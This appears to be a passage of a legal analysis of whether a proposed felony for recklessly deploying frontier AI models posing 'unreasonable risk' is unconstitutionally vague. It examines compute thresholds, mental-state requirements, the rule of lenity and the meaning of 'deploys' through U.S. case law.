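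A statute could reduce the problem by naming the version of the test and counting only the best score the developer had obtained, or knew about, before release. A jury could then work from the developer's own records. But the developer would have a reason not to look for setups that produce higher scores, so the law would also need to require a minimum testing effort. Developers can also train a model on tasks like those in a public test, which may raise its score more than its general ability.

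A high score also wouldn't always show whether a model meets the bill's standard. Humans could solve all of ARC-AGI-3's environments when it appeared in March 2026, so a full score is decent evidence that a model matches people at this kind of task but poor evidence that it exceeds them. Matching people would have counted under the sponsors' first summary, but the introduced bill requires the model to exceed them.

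### Counting training operations

Computing power is much easier to define. Training a model consists of an enormous number of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, and the total is the number of training operations. For the most common kind of language model, engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

> operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

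The company can check the estimate against its hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they will complete that training run in about 52 days. They would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. A company plans such a run months ahead, pays for the chips and keeps logs, so it can foresee when it would reach the threshold and stop before then.

A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations should be clear enough for a criminal law, because developers understand the number, which is what matters under *Hoffman Estates*, and prosecutors would look for the same fact. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill uses 10^26, like the California and New York bills, and specifies "integer or floating-point operations", which prevents disputes about which kind of arithmetic counts. According to Stan, the pause in S. 5493 starts at 10^25, a tenth of the threshold in those bills.

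Some disputes would remain:

- **Fine-tuning.** One company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company performed that many, and the second may not know the first one's total.
- **Distillation.** A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model may inherit much of the large one's ability while using a fraction of the computing. New York's June 2025 text dealt with this by also covering some models distilled from a frontier model.
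- **Combined runs.** A developer may merge several models, restart a failed run, or have a model generate millions of practice answers and learn from the best ones. The law has to specify whether all of that computing counts.

A legislature can settle each of these questions with a sentence or two. Until it does, they matter mainly to developers near the threshold, and under *Petrillo*, difficult cases near a line do not make a law void. A developer in doubt could also leave a margin below the threshold, which is hardly possible with an "unreasonable risk" standard because nobody knows how large the margin should be.

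### A clear line in the wrong place

The number of operations is a poor measure of danger, however. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The model clause borrows New York's June 2025 definition of a frontier model, so it would not apply to these models unless they were distilled from larger ones. Without such distillation, the clause would not cover a developer who released one with no safeguards, knowing that it was dangerous.

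Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had usually been too high. The company can therefore tell from its logs whether it has crossed the threshold, but outsiders cannot reliably do so. A prosecutor who relied on published estimates might investigate a company that had stayed below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would help for a while. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates this improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and fewer than 10^25 after about 15 months. Congress would have to keep amending the statute or let an agency change the threshold,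 and letting an agency do so would raise the delegation problem.

A low threshold would also catch harmless models. A system that predicts the weather might use 10^25 operations and be useless to a terrorist. The count is also the same whether a developer adds strong safeguards or none. For these reasons, the California and New York bills used computing power to decide which developers had duties, and described the danger in other terms. The pause in S. 5493 instead prohibits training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. According to the sponsors' summary, the prison terms apply to violations of both the pause and the permanent ban, so someone could face prison for training a harmless model that was large enough.

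Vagueness doctrine would not prevent that result, because it requires only that people can tell what the law forbids and that officials have a standard to follow. A clear but arbitrary law, such as a ban on training AI models on Tuesdays, would meet that requirement. Other constitutional limits would seldom help either, since courts generally uphold business regulation if the legislature had any rational basis for it, and computing power has some connection with ability. Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

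Like a compute threshold, the blood-alcohol limit is imprecise, because some drivers are dangerous at 0.07 percent and others drive tolerably at 0.09. But alcohol affects drivers much as it did 30 years ago, while the capability a developer can get from 10^26 operations changes every few months. Congress could require both a compute threshold and a dangerous test result before anyone faces prison. This would protect the developer of a harmless weather model that exceeds the threshold, but an equally dangerous system trained below the threshold would remain legal.

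## How far a mental-state requirement cures vagueness

A legislature could keep a flexible phrase such as "unreasonable risk" instead of setting a numerical threshold, and punish only people who had a guilty state of mind. Courts often accept this as at least a partial cure for vagueness. A vague law is unfair mainly because it takes people by surprise, and someone who knew she was breaking it has no reason to be surprised. But mental-state requirements usually concern the facts, and a developer can know every fact about a model without knowing whether its risk counts as "unreasonable" under the law.

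### Sparing people who were surprised

In the leading case, Sheriff Screws of Baker County, Georgia, and two other officers arrested Robert Hall, a Black man, on a charge of stealing a tyre. They handcuffed him, beat him for 15 to 30 minutes and dragged him dying into the jail. Federal prosecutors charged them under a law against "willfully" depriving anyone of constitutional rights. Those rights include due process, whose meaning courts keep revising, so an official might go to prison for an act that a court declared unconstitutional only afterwards.

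In *Screws v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court upheld the law but ordered a new trial. Four justices read "willfully" to require a purpose to take away a right that the Constitution, a statute or a court decision had already made specific. An official with that purpose defies a known rule and cannot complain that nobody warned him. The trial judge had not told the jury to look for such a purpose. Justice William O. Douglas, who wrote for the four, conceded that wilful conduct "cannot make definite that which is undefined", so on his reading the requirement cures vagueness only where the right is already defined.

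Three dissenting justices thought the definite rule was missing. They asked how the "black heart of the defendant" could help him know which rights the law protected when judges could not list them. Douglas had cited an Idaho law against grazing sheep on any range "usually occupied" by a cattle grower. The Court had upheld that law partly because Idaho required intent or criminal negligence for every crime. The dissenters answered that people in Idaho already knew what a range was, and that the mental-state requirement gave them extra protection but did not define the crime.

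To cure vagueness, a mental-state requirement also has to apply to the uncertain part of the offence. Pennsylvania required doctors who performed abortions to try to save the fetus if there was "sufficient reason to believe that the fetus may be viable". A doctor who failed to try could face a homicide charge. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the doctor was at least negligent in causing the death, but not that the doctor was at fault in judging viability.

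In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down this law, calling it little more than "a trap for those who act in good faith." One medical witness had defined viability as a 5 percent chance of survival, or at least 2 or 3 percent. Two others put it at 10 percent, and a fourth thought percentages were misleading. Doctors who agreed about a fetus's chances could therefore disagree about whether it was viable, just as jurors who agree on the odds of a disaster can disagree about whether a release was unreasonable. The Court has since overruled the abortion decisions behind *Colautti*, but the point about mental states does not depend on them.

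The model clause leaves room for the same mistake. It punishes anyone who "recklessly deploys" an AI model that creates an unreasonable risk, and a prosecutor might argue that "recklessly" describes only the act of deploying. A court would probably apply the word to the risk as well, but a careful drafter would make that explicit.

In two later cases, the mental-state requirement only partly addressed the vagueness problem. Lana Acty's shop in Iowa sold bongs, roach clips and "Coke Kits". The federal law against selling drug paraphernalia across state lines did not mention a state of mind, but the Supreme Court read one in when it decided *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994). The seller had to know that customers in general were likely to use the items with drugs, but did not have to know that the law classed them as paraphernalia.

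When Acty argued that the law was vague, the justices relied first on its list of 15 forbidden items, then on eight factors for judging other goods, and only then on the seller's knowledge. They warned that scales, razor blades and mirrors might raise more serious concerns because they also have innocent uses. A frontier model is closer to a razor blade than to a bong because most of its users mean no harm. The model clause also lacks a list of forbidden items.

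In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on one method of abortion against a vagueness challenge, relying on both the ban's anatomical landmarks and its mental-state requirement. A doctor committed the crime only if they deliberately delivered a living fetus past a specified landmark, for the purpose of an act they knew would kill it. Unlike a doctor checking whether a fetus has passed a landmark, a developer cannot see when a model's risk becomes unreasonable.

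### The circularity objection

Legal scholars have taken up the *Screws* dissenters' complaint. Michael Mannheimer points out in *Vagueness as Impossibility* that the Court lets a mental-state requirement save a vague law even though the requirement typically concerns knowledge of the facts, not knowledge that the law covers them. Suppose the company in the virus example knows for certain that its release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths. Even with all the facts, it cannot tell whether the release is a crime, because a rule against "knowingly" creating an unreasonable risk does not define which risks are unreasonable.

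Mannheimer would instead ask whether people can comply with the law. That test might help developers less than the present doctrine does, because a company can always comply with the model clause by not releasing its model.

Defenders of a mental-state requirement can reply that it only has to ensure that nobody goes to prison without warning, which it can do without defining the crime. An executive who writes "this is indefensible, but ship it" knows she is doing something she considers indefensible, and that is warning enough wherever the law draws the exact line. Prosecutors can also prove such mental states, since juries decide questions of "knowledge, belief and intent" every day, as the Supreme Court noted in *Williams*.

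The reply is convincing for that executive. It does not help an executive who knew the same figures but sincerely thought the risk acceptable. If awareness of the facts is enough for guilt, a jury could convict both. The reply also does little to address arbitrary enforcement, because jurors who find a guilty mind still have no measure of how much risk is too much.

### Similar drugs and improper prescriptions

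Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. Federal law treats a drug sold for human consumption as banned if it is "substantially similar" to a listed drug in chemical structure and effects. McFadden said he did not know that the law covered his powders. The trial judge told jurors that the law required only that he knowingly distribute the powders for people to consume, and they convicted him on nine counts.

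In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove more about McFadden's knowledge than the jury instruction had required. They could show that he knew federal drug law controlled the powder, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue of a banned drug, even if he had never heard of the law. McFadden had argued that the law would be too vague without such a requirement. The Court thought the law's meaning was plain, and added that a mental-state requirement eases vagueness and limits prosecutors' discretion. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had mattered.

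A seller who knows that drug law covers his product has enough warning. McFadden seems to have known this, because some of his labels used the statute's wording and said the packets contained no analogues. The warning is less certain for a seller who knows only his product's features. The Court compared him to someone who knows that a powder is heroin. But heroin is on a list of controlled drugs, whereas two chemists might disagree about whether a product is "substantially similar" to a listed drug, because similarity is a matter of degree.

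Chief Justice John Roberts declined to join the part of the opinion that treated knowing a drug's identity as enough to meet the mental-state requirement. He asked readers to guess which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance (hydrocodone is). Rory Little, who analysed the decision for SCOTUSblog, called the disagreement small "but not unimportant". It would matter more for AI because no official list of banned models exists, so a prosecutor would usually have to rely on what the developer knew about its model's features.

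*Ruan v. United States* (2022) better supports the idea that a mental-state requirement cures vagueness. Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn were doctors licensed to prescribe controlled drugs. Distributing those drugs is a crime "except as authorized", and a regulation authorises prescriptions only for "a legitimate medical purpose" in "the usual course" of professional practice. The Supreme Court set aside both doctors' convictions. It held that once a doctor produces some evidence that a prescription was authorised, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knew or intended that it was not.

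The Court relied partly on the vagueness of the regulation. When good and bad prescriptions are hard to tell apart, doctors may stop giving proper treatment for fear of prison, and a demanding mental-state requirement reduces that danger. The government had proposed convicting doctors who did not make an objectively reasonable effort to comply. The majority rejected that standard because it would make guilt depend on the mind of a hypothetical reasonable doctor. Abbe Gluck saw the decision as a victory for doctors who prescribe innovative treatments they believe are legitimate. A developer trying a new kind of safeguard would want the same protection.

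The government warned that bad doctors would escape conviction by claiming eccentric views of their authority. The majority answered that jurors may infer knowledge from the circumstances, and that the more unreasonable a claimed belief is, the less likely they are to accept it. In an article also called *Ruan v. United States*, Larkin (2023) asked whether the ruling was important or "merely sound and fury". If jurors readily infer a guilty mind from bad practice, the ruling's effect may be modest. But that inference depends on settled professional practice, which frontier AI mostly lacks.

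In *Ruan*, the Court interpreted the words "knowingly or intentionally" in a statute, so the decision would not require a court to replace recklessness with knowledge in the model clause. But it shows that the justices see loose wording as a reason to require a guilty mind about the loosely worded part.

### What "recklessly" adds

Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless only if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk and doing so is "a gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

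Conscious disregard is the only part of recklessness that concerns what the accused was thinking. If an executive's staff never told her about an alarming test, and she had no other reason to suspect a problem, she was not reckless.

"Substantial" has no numerical threshold, and its meaning depends on what is at stake. The 1 in 6 chance of death in Russian roulette is clearly substantial. A 1 in 10,000 chance might be trivial for a minor injury but substantial for 100 deaths, and the code does not settle that.

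Whether a risk is "unjustifiable" depends partly on the reasons for taking it. A surgeon may perform an operation that will probably kill the patient if the patient would certainly die without it. Under the code, jurors must consider the purpose of the conduct, so a developer could argue that its model's benefits count, whereas the phrase "unreasonable risk" leaves open whether they do. The code does not specify how many expected deaths a useful model can justify.

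A "gross deviation" standard protects people whose conduct is close to lawful, because a small error of judgment is not enough to convict them. But jurors still decide after the fact whether a deviation was gross, and in *Hall* the standard did not give the defendant, a Georgia mother, fair warning.

A further complication is that the model clause applies recklessness to something that is already a risk. The jury would have to ask whether the accused disregarded a substantial chance that the model created an unreasonable risk, and the same evidence could point to different verdicts. Suppose an executive in the virus example thinks each of the three estimates, which run from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100, is equally likely to be right. A prosecutor could say that she ignored a one-in-three chance that the release was unreasonable, which is surely substantial. Her lawyer could average the estimates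 to about 1 in 300 and argue that the release was reasonable. At $1.3 billion for 100 deaths, the expected loss is then about $4.4 million, slightly less than the $5 million cost of the safeguard she declined to buy.

### Four versions of the model clause

The versions below differ only in the words between "Whoever deploys a frontier model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and "commits a felony".

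| Mental state | Words added | Documents that might prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | "when a reasonable developer would have recognised that risk" | A test plan with the virus tests crossed out; published warnings about similar models |
| Recklessness | "consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable chance that it does so" | The 1 in 100 estimate and the executive's reply to it; minutes of the decision not to buy the safeguard |
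| Knowledge | "knowing that it does so" | A risk assessment that the executive accepted as correct before the release |
| Wilfulness | "knowing that the law forbids the deployment" | A warning from the attorney general; messages about hiding test results from investigators |

Under the negligence version, prosecutors would have to prove that a competent developer would have recognised the danger, even if the executive did not. This version would not protect people who were surprised by the danger, since they are the people it is meant to punish. "Unreasonable" would remain as vague as before, though a court that followed the Model Penal Code would also require a gross deviation from ordinary care.

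The recklessness version requires proof that the executive understood a serious warning and released the model anyway. It would protect someone who never received the 1 in 100 estimate. It is less clear that it would protect an executive who read all three estimates and honestly relied on the middle one, because she knew of a danger but could not have looked up how much danger the law allows.

The knowledge version would be much harder to prove when experts disagree, because an executive can truthfully say that she did not know which team was right. If all three teams had agreed on 1 in 10,000 and she had accepted their figure, prosecutors could prove that she knew the size of the risk. Her guilt would then depend on whether she also had to know that the risk was unreasonable. *McFadden* suggests that knowing the relevant facts may be enough, while *Ruan* suggests that it may not be. If the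 facts are enough, this version removes uncertainty about the science but not about the law. A legislature that wants to give defendants the greater protection should state that the accused must have known the risk was unreasonable.

The wilfulness version comes closest to fully curing lack of notice, because an executive who knows that a release is illegal cannot claim surprise. But hardly anyone could know this until a court had explained what "unreasonable" means. A warning from the attorney general shows only what the attorney general thinks. Early convictions would probably need extreme facts, such as an executive who privately called a release criminal and then concealed the evidence. A company could also ask several law firms for advice until one approved the release, then rely on that opinion to show good faith. If it did not rely on legal advice, lawyer-client confidentiality would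 normally prevent prosecutors from seeing the advice.

Even under the wilfulness version, a jury would have to decide separately whether the risk was unreasonable, because an executive's belief that she was breaking the law would not make a safe release illegal. Prosecutors could charge fewer people, which supports the Court's view that mental-state requirements limit discretion. But the choice of whom to charge might be unfair in another way, because a company that records its staff's worst fears produces better evidence against itself than one that discourages staff from writing them down.

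All four versions still depend on the undefined phrase. The mental states in *Boyce* and *National Dairy* clarified the crime more because each concerned something definite, a safer route in *Boyce* and the destruction of competitors in *National Dairy*.

### Testing less

Requiring either recklessness or knowledge gives a company a reason not to run a test that might incriminate it. American courts partly address this through the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. McFadden himself asked for a jury instruction that covered a seller who "deliberately avoided knowledge" of what his powders were.

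If a safety engineer writes that a model will probably fail its virus test, and an executive cancels the test to keep the result out of the files, a jury could use the doctrine of willful blindness to treat the executive as knowing what she avoided learning. It could also find her reckless without that doctrine, because she was already aware of a serious danger. Willful blindness is much less help against a company that never hires a safety engineer, because its executives may have only a general idea that large models can be dangerous, which is true of every frontier release.

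A negligence standard would remove the incentive to avoid investigating, because ignorance is no defence when a reasonable developer would have investigated. But it would also remove the protection for people who were surprised by the risk. A separate duty to run specified tests before release, of the kind Ebers accepted, avoids that trade-off. Prosecutors would not need to prove what the tests would have shown.

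### Executives who were never told

A chief executive can also remain ignorant because subordinates handle the details. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about them. He delegated the problem, but inspectors later found that the rodents were still there. A jury convicted him of five misdemeanours under the federal food and drug law, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

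In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's convictions. Prosecutors had to prove that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he had personally done anything wrong or had meant to break the law. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence.

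If a legislature applied that rule to "unreasonable risk", the mental-state requirement would do much less to cure the vagueness. An executive could be guilty without having seen the 1 in 100 estimate, so she could no longer be assumed to have had notice from her own awareness of the risk. Park at least knew that food warehouses should not contain rodents, and inspectors could see them. An AI executive would be responsible for preventing something her experts could not agree how to identify.

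*Park* would not apply to the model clause as written. In that case, the court interpreted a law with no mental-state requirement for the basic offence. The model clause requires recklessness, and a court should require proof that each executive on trial was reckless. The company might be easier to convict, because courts commonly attribute to a company what its employees learn in their work.

The severity of the penalty also matters. The food and drug law made Park's offence a misdemeanour, though misdemeanours can still lead to prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives after contaminated eggs made people ill. Courts have disagreed about whether a legislature can create a felony that doesn't require proof of criminal intent. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *United States v. Wulff* (1985), a federal appeals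 court ruled that it violated due process to make selling protected birds a felony without requiring such proof, because of the severe penalty and the damage to a convicted person's reputation. Another federal appeals court upheld the same felony provision the following year.

Holding someone responsible for a violation she did not know about is easier to justify when the law imposes a definite duty than when it requires a judgment about risk. A law could make a chief executive guilty of a misdemeanour if her company releases a frontier model without running the required tests and she had the power to stop the release. She could protect herself by asking for the test records before she approved the release.

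## The rule of lenity and narrow readings by courts

A court that finds a criminal law unclear can sometimes give it a narrower meaning instead of striking it down, sparing a defendant whose conduct falls outside that meaning. The rule of lenity does this for an ambiguous law, which has two or more distinct readings. It helps much less with a vague law, which may have only one reading but no clear boundary.

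### Two readings of "deploys"

If the model clause left "deploys" undefined, a court could read the word to include or exclude use inside the company, and the rule of lenity could lead it to adopt the narrower reading, which excludes that use.

"Unreasonable risk" offers no such choice. A developer who puts the chance of critical harm at 1 in 10,000 might ask the court to read the phrase as covering only risks above 1 in 1,000. Other developers could ask for 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. None of these thresholds comes from the phrase itself, and a court that always chose the most lenient one would eliminate the crime.

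Whether a model's benefits count is one question within the phrase that does have two possible answers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The model clause doesn't say whether benefits count, so a court might use lenity to count them. In the virus example, that could decide the case if the only effective precaution were to withhold a valuable model. But jurors would still have no instruction on how to compare money with deaths.

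Legislators have used "deploy" in both senses:

| Text | Supplying a model to outsiders | Using it inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 | Covered | Covered, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Covered | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered | Not covered |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 | Covered | Not covered |
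| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 | Covered | Covered |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also define deployment to exclude access that a developer gives outsiders to develop or evaluate a model, so a developer does not deploy a model by sending it to an independent tester.

These definitions could matter even if the clause left the word undefined, because a court looks at related laws before it considers lenity. A company charged over internal use would cite the enacted definitions in California and New York. It could also cite the FRONTIER Act, which lists "whether to deploy" a model and whether to use it internally as separate decisions, though a bill that has not passed is weak evidence. The prosecution would answer that engineers often talk about deploying software to colleagues, and that a model can escape its developer's control without going on sale. The judge would not apply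 lenity if either side's argument was clearly better.

A developer can win on a narrow reading without lenity. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had used a police database for a purpose his department prohibited. The Supreme Court relied mainly on the text and structure of a computer-crime law to hold that it did not cover him. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court also noted that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading personal email at work. An AI company could make the same argument against treating all internal use as deployment, but the argument would be weaker because the model clause also requires an unreasonable risk and recklessness.

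Lenity could also settle some disputes about computing power. A model might pass the threshold only because a second company fine-tuned it. If the law does not specify whose operations count, it has two readings, and the narrower one protects the second company. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by adding the computing power used in the original training to that used in later fine-tuning.

### How much doubt is enough

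The justices disagree about how much doubt must remain before lenity applies. In the 1990s, a federal law added five years to the sentence of anyone who "carries a firearm" during a drug crime. Frank Muscarello drove to a marijuana sale with a handgun in the locked glove compartment of his truck, and argued that a person carries a gun only when it is on them.

In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected Muscarello's argument by five votes to four, reasoning that "carry" ordinarily includes carrying in a vehicle. The majority held that some ambiguity is not enough for lenity, because most laws are ambiguous to some degree. The rule applies only if a court can still only guess what Congress intended after trying every aid to interpretation. The four dissenters, who included Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Antonin Scalia, would have resolved the ambiguity in Muscarello's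 favor.

Justice Kavanaugh restated the majority's approach as a two-part test in *Shular v. United States* (2020), a case about whether earlier cocaine convictions triggered a 15-year minimum sentence. Lenity applies only if a court has used all the traditional tools of interpretation and the law is still "grievously ambiguous". Kavanaugh accepted Scalia's criticism that this phrase does not specify how much ambiguity is enough, but replied that "atmospherics can matter".

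Justice Gorsuch attacked the test two years later, in *Wooden v. United States* (2022). William Wooden had broken into ten storage units in one building in one night. Lower courts counted these as crimes on ten different occasions, which raised his minimum sentence for a later gun offence to 15 years. All nine justices agreed that this was wrong. The majority relied on several factors, such as the time and place of the burglaries. Gorsuch thought these factors would produce inconsistent results, and would have decided the case by lenity.

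In his view, a court should rule for the defendant whenever the text leaves a reasonable doubt, and should not use legislative history or unstated purposes to remove that doubt. He traced the word "grievous" to a 1974 opinion in which the Court did not need the term, because it had found the law clear. He asked whether anyone would accept losing a home under an ambiguous law because the ambiguity was not "grievous". Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined this part of his opinion.

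Kavanaugh answered that judges often disagree about whether a law is ambiguous, so an easier test would lead to inconsistent results. He preferred to protect people who lacked notice through mental-state requirements, if necessary by making prosecutors prove that the accused knew the conduct was illegal. Requiring that proof would make the model clause similar to its wilfulness version. But a court could hardly add this requirement, because the clause already specifies recklessness.

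The two versions of lenity can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a judge has used every interpretive tool and thinks it 60 percent likely that "deploys" covers internal use. Under Kavanaugh's version, she would apply that reading because it is the best one. Under Gorsuch's, the 40 percent chance that the company is right would surely be a reasonable doubt, so the company should win.

Gorsuch invoked lenity again in *Bittner v. United States* (2023). Alexandru Bittner had failed to file five annual reports covering 272 foreign bank accounts. The maximum civil penalty for a non-wilful violation was $10,000, so he owed up to $50,000 if each report counted as one violation and up to $2.72 million if each account did. The Supreme Court chose the lower figure by five votes to four.

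Gorsuch added that lenity supported this result. The government's public guidance had pointed to a penalty for each report, which made its new position unfair. The word "violation" also appeared in the criminal part of the law, where counting accounts rather than reports would expose someone in Bittner's position who acted wilfully to 1,360 years in prison instead of 25. Gorsuch thought lenity applied to civil penalties too, a view that would cover the fines in New York's June 2025 bill. However, only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined this part of the opinion, according to Willamette Law Online's *Bittner v. United States* (2023).

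Later decisions have not settled the dispute. Corriston (2024) points out that in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the Court accepted that a sentencing law had "two grammatically permissible readings" but refused to apply lenity. The same year, *Snyder v. United States* held that a federal bribery law does not cover rewards that state and local officials receive for past acts. The majority gave six reasons, including fair notice. Gorsuch agreed with the result and wrote that, whatever the majority called it, "lenity is what's at work behind today's decision".

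Harawa's December 2025 article, *Reviving lenity*, describes the rule of lenity as "in disarray". He reports that every federal appeals court has used both versions of the rule, and that the full Fifth Circuit thinks the Supreme Court has not chosen between them. Almost anywhere, a developer's lawyer could therefore cite precedent for the easier test, and a prosecutor could cite precedent for the harder one.

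The Court has been more willing to read regulatory laws narrowly than criminal laws. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. *New Grounds for Lenity* (2025) criticizes the Court for giving regulated industries the benefit of the doubt under this doctrine but not giving it to criminal defendants. Johnson (2025), in *Major-Questions Lenity*, sees similar reasoning emerging in some of the Court's narrow readings of criminal laws. An AI company charged with a felony could use both arguments, because it is both a defendant and part of an industry whose regulation is a major political question.

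### Cutting a vague law down to its core

A court can sometimes save a vague law by keeping only the part that everyone understands. In 1988, Congress made it a crime to use a fraudulent scheme to deprive someone of "the intangible right of honest services", but it did not define that phrase. Prosecutors used the law against Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of the energy company Enron. They said he had misled shareholders about the company's finances, but they did not accuse him of taking bribes.

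In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited honest-services fraud to schemes involving bribes or kickbacks and held that Skilling had not committed it. The majority reasoned that such schemes were the core of the earlier honest-services decisions, which Congress had meant to revive. Scalia, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Anthony Kennedy, would have found the law too vague. He called the majority's approach "not interpretation but invention", because the earlier decisions had also covered other kinds of disloyalty and Congress had not chosen among them.

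Narrowing did not remove all the uncertainty. Joseph Percoco, an aide to New York Governor Andrew Cuomo, left his government job for several months to manage Cuomo's re-election campaign. During that time, he accepted payments to help a property developer with a state agency. The trial judge told jurors that Percoco could owe the public his honest services even as a private citizen if he "dominated and controlled any governmental business" and officials relied on him because of a special relationship.

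In *Percoco v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this instruction was too vague, partly because it could cover a well-connected lobbyist. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, thought the law itself was still too vague, 13 years after *Skilling*. The same objection could arise if a judge tried to clarify the model clause by telling jurors to convict if "a responsible developer" would have held the AI model back.

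The model clause would most clearly cover a case like the nerve-agent example, in which a company releases a model without safeguards despite its own test results. A court could confine the crime to developers who knew of such a result and left out protections that any competent company would have used. That limit would give good notice, but a court would have difficulty finding it in the statute. The *Skilling* majority had decades of decisions to work from, whereas nobody has ever been tried for creating an unreasonable AI risk.

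The clause's definition of critical harm offers a better starting point. When a human wrongdoer causes the harm, the definition already requires that better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. A court might use that statutory language to infer that a risk is "unreasonable" when the developer left out a reasonable safeguard that would have reduced it.

However, this reading would have the same drawback as a rule based on *Boyce*, because it would not cover a model that no safeguard can make safe. The definition also imposes the condition only for harm by human wrongdoers, which suggests that the legislature did not want it for a model acting alone. A court that applied the condition to every case would come close to rewriting the law. A court that set a limit of 1 in 10,000 would plainly go too far, because nothing in the text or its history supports that number.

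Courts can reinterpret a vague criminal law to save it only if they narrow the crime. In *Davis*, the Supreme Court rejected the government's proposal to judge defendants by their actual conduct, partly because it would have exposed more people to punishment. Justice Gorsuch noted that nobody had identified a case in which the Court had widened a criminal law to save it.

Only a state's own courts can give a binding interpretation of its laws. If New York enacted the model clause and a developer challenged it in federal court, the judge could not impose a narrower reading of her own. She might have to predict how the New York courts would interpret the clause, or ask the state's highest court.

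### Stretching a law by surprise

A court can also deny fair notice by reading a clear law more broadly than anyone expected. In 1960, two Black students sat down in the restaurant area of a drugstore in Columbia, South Carolina. The store refused to serve Black customers there, but nobody had told the students not to enter. When they stayed after the manager asked them to leave, police arrested them under a law against entering someone's land after the owner had forbidden it. South Carolina's highest court upheld their trespass convictions by reading "entry" to include staying after being told to leave.

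In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed convictions that rested on an unexpected judicial expansion of a criminal law. It held that applying such an expansion to past conduct is as unfair as applying a law passed after the event. The Court thought that a law that seems precise but that courts later read more broadly could mislead people even more than a vague one, because they have no reason to suspect that it covers them.

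*Bouie* would help an AI company if the clause defined deployment as supplying a model to outsiders and a court then convicted the company for internal use. It would help less against a broad reading of "unreasonable risk", because a developer should expect from those words that a jury might find a particular risk unreasonable. The Court later confirmed in *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001) that judges may still develop the law gradually. They violate due process only when a new interpretation is "unexpected and indefensible" in light of earlier law.

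### California and New York

State courts follow their own rules when they interpret state crimes. This matters for AI because many leading developers are headquartered in California. New York's amended act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, according to Gluck.

California and New York have formally abolished strict construction, the older name for lenity. Under section 4 of the California Penal Code, the rule "has no application to this Code," and courts must follow "the fair import" of the words to advance the code's aims and justice. Section 5.00 of the New York Penal Law is similar.

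Even so, California courts sometimes read a crime in the defendant's favour. Robert Keeler attacked his pregnant former wife and killed the fetus, and prosecutors charged him with murdering "a human being". In *Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970), the California Supreme Court held that the legislature of 1872 had not meant the phrase to include a fetus. It also relied on *Bouie*, reasoning that Keeler could not have foreseen a broader reading. The legislature added "or a fetus" to the murder law the same year.

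More recent California decisions make lenity a last resort. *People v. Avery* (2002) limits it to cases where two reasonable readings are about equally convincing and the court can only guess what the legislature intended. This standard, which is close to Kavanaugh's, would give little help to a company whose reading of "deploys" was plausible but somewhat weaker than the prosecutor's.

New York courts have used language more generous to defendants. In *People v. Ditta* (1981), the state's highest court said that section 5.00 lets judges reject strained or overly technical readings, but not punish conduct outside the law. It added in *People v. Green* (1986) that if a criminal law has two plausible readings, a court should adopt the one that favours the defendant. The same company might therefore win in New York and lose in California, although judges in either state could avoid the issue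 by finding that the law has only one plausible meaning.

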